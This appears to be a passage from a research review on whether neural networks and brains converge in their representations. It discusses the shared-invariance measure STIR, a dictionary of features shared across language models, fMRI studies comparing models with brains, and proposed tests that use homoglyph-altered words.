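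Agreement between models also varies among unaltered inputs. Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, rotated the representations of four vision models to match each other as closely as possible, then measured how much the representations of each image still differed. Alignment with language models was up to twice as high on the images where the vision models agreed most as on other images. An average over a convenient sample can therefore hide large differences between inputs, and models may well disagree on altered words.

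### Shared invariance between two networks

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, developed a measure that tests directly whether one network ignores what another ignores. They call it STIR, for "similarity through inverted representations". It works as follows:

1. Choose a reference network *m*<sub>1</sub>, a target network *m*<sub>2</sub> and a set of ordinary images *X*.
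2. For each image, generate a metamer for *m*<sub>1</sub>, starting from random noise. Call the new set *X′*.
3. Give both sets to *m*<sub>2</sub> and measure how similar its two sets of representations are, using CKA.
4. Repeat with new samples and average the scores.

STIR(*m*<sub>2</sub> | *m*<sub>1</sub>) is the average of CKA(*m*<sub>2</sub>(*X*), *m*<sub>2</sub>(*X′*)). Ordinary comparisons use CKA(*m*<sub>1</sub>(*X*), *m*<sub>2</sub>(*X*)), which involves no altered images. Nanda and colleagues argue that such comparisons can't measure invariance, because finding out what a network ignores requires changing its input.

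They trained pairs of small image networks, identical except for their random starting points, on photos in ten categories. In some pairs, one or both networks had adversarial training:

| Pair of networks | Ordinary CKA | STIR in each direction |
|---|---|---|
| Both with standard training | 0.967 | 0.61 and 0.56 |
| Both with adversarial training | 0.937 | 0.93 and 0.94 |
| One of each | 0.536 | 0.51 and 0.41 |

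The two standard networks looked almost identical on ordinary photos but shared far fewer invariances than the adversarially trained pair. They gave the artificial images the same label only 52% of the time in one direction and 35% in the other, compared with about 90% for the adversarially trained networks. This fits the finding that metamers made for one network usually fail on others.

The measure depends on which network's invariances are tested on the other. In the mixed pair, the standard network shared more of the adversarially trained network's invariances (0.51) than the reverse (0.41). In the extreme case, a network that gives the same output for every input shares all the invariances of any other network, but no useful network shares all of its invariances.

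Adversarial training doesn't always produce the same invariances. Networks trained with three versions of it were about equally accurate and robust, yet many of the scores between them were only around 0.5. When Nanda and colleagues searched for image changes that affected the target network but not the reference network, scores fell below 0.1 for every pair. As with metamers, the scores depend on how the images are chosen as well as on the networks.

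The perturbation test amounts to STIR with people as the reference and the model as the target. *X* is a set of words, and *X′* is the same words with changes that people ignore. Nanda and colleagues note that most research on robustness already implicitly uses people as the reference. Rawal and Toneva take the same approach when they compare language models by the invariances they share.

STIR's use of CKA would matter for text, because CKA doesn't change when a whole set of representations shifts by the same amount in the same direction. If every Cyrillic letter caused the same shift in a model's internal state, STIR could be 1 even though *d*(*x*, *x′*) was large for every word. This may be an advantage for a test of concepts, because merely detecting the odd letter wouldn't lower the model's score.

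### Features shared across language models

A model's whole internal state combines everything the model represents about an input. Sparse autoencoders separate the state into features, which might be easier to match between models. But researchers usually train a separate autoencoder for each model, and the lists of features match only partly, even when the training data are the same.

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained one list of features, called a dictionary, for four language models from different developers, each with about a billion parameters. Because the models split text into different tokens, a program first matched stretches of tokens that spelled the same text. Each model had its own mapping from its internal state to the shared features and back.

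The shared dictionary captured 96.6% as much of the variation in the models' internal states as separate dictionaries did. When features were selected separately for each model, the correlation in feature strength between models was 1.8 times as high as for features that were trained separately and then matched. Training produced some of this agreement, because it rewarded features from one model that could reconstruct another's state. Ognev and colleagues claim only that a shared dictionary can be learned for the models they tested, and they present convergence as one possible explanation.

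The study didn't use altered text, but its system would suit such a test well. Researchers could find a shared feature for legal responsibility, then give all four models "liability", its Cyrillic version and "viability". If the feature became active in every model for both versions of "liability" but not for "viability", the models would share an invariance to the Cyrillic change and a sensitivity to the change in meaning, despite their different tokenizers. If the Cyrillic version activated the feature in only some of the models, that would show that models can share a feature on clean text without sharing its invariances.

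Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, give a reason to expect such failures. They propose that models agree on which attributes an input has but weight them differently, which would explain why models can agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They found that sparse features often match better between models than the full internal states do, and that models agree more about common words than rare ones. Their results suggest that the noise in a word's representation is proportional to 1/√*f*, where *f* is the word's frequency, so a word 100 times rarer would have ten times as much noise.

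The experiment used ordinary English words, so applying its result to altered ones is speculative. The string "liаbility" with a Cyrillic letter is extremely rare, so models should disagree about it a great deal if they treat it as a new word. If they connect it with "liability" in their early layers, they should agree about it nearly as much as they do about the common word. Comparing the altered string with an unaltered word of the same rarity would distinguish these possibilities.

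### Language models and brains

Models can agree with each other without resembling people. Brain imaging provides some evidence on whether they do resemble people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies that used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which records changes in blood flow in the brain. In most of them, people and a model received the same material, such as a story. The researchers then fitted a linear formula to predict brain activity from the model's internal state and checked how well the predictions correlated with the recordings.

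Several of the studies found that larger models predicted brain activity better. But when Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size and design, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. A larger model has more numbers per word, so the formula has more inputs and can fit brain activity better whether or not the model has learned anything. This resembles the problem that Gröger and colleagues found with CKA. In another of the studies, training on 100 million words produced nearly as good a match as training on billions.

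López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports convergence between models and brains. But the evidence seems too weak to show that more capable models become more brain-like, because Lin and colleagues' result offers a simpler explanation for the effect of size. Other studies in the review suggest that trained models do capture something about how the brain processes language, since some of the match between models and brains remains after accounting for individual words and for how well the model predicts the next word.

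Like neighbour overlap on clean inputs, a match on ordinary stories doesn't test invariance. To test it, researchers could fit the formula on ordinary text, then use it to predict people's brain activity as they read altered text. If readers' language areas respond to "liabilty" much as they do to "liability" but the model's internal state changes, the predictions should get worse. Areas that process word shapes would need separate treatment, since they respond to some font changes.

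### Three claims about convergence

Discussions of convergence often run together three different claims:

- **Models agree with each other.**
- **Models agree with people.**
- **Models and people agree because the world forces them to.**

The perturbation test most directly measures whether models agree with people. If two models both sort a set of altered words exactly as people do, they must also agree with each other on that set. But models can agree with each other without agreeing with people. For example, two models that split text into tokens the same way may make the same mistakes on homoglyphs that people read correctly.

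The test can also show how far models agree with each other if researchers report results for each item. Suppose two models each misread 20% of the altered words. If their errors were unrelated, they would overlap on about 4% of the words. If they overlap on 15%, the errors are related, though perhaps only because some items are harder for any system. Average scores would be the same in both cases.

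Passing the test is weak evidence for the causal claim that the world forces agreement, because language models could have picked up people's habits from human writing. Huh and colleagues mention other explanations, including that developers often aim for human-like systems and that most developers use similar hardware. Agreement on changes to physical objects, such as new lighting or a new viewpoint, would be better evidence than agreement on spelling changes, since spelling is a human convention. This evidence would be especially useful if it came from systems that had learned without human text or labels.

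Training experiments could test the explanation more directly. The theory of natural latents implies that what a system should ignore depends on what varies independently in its data. A researcher could train one model on documents with randomly varying fonts and another on documents in which each font always goes with a particular subject, then change the fonts and compare the models' responses. If only the first model ignored the font changes, that would be evidence that the structure of the data determines which changes a model ignores. It would also mean that models trained on differently structured data needn't converge.
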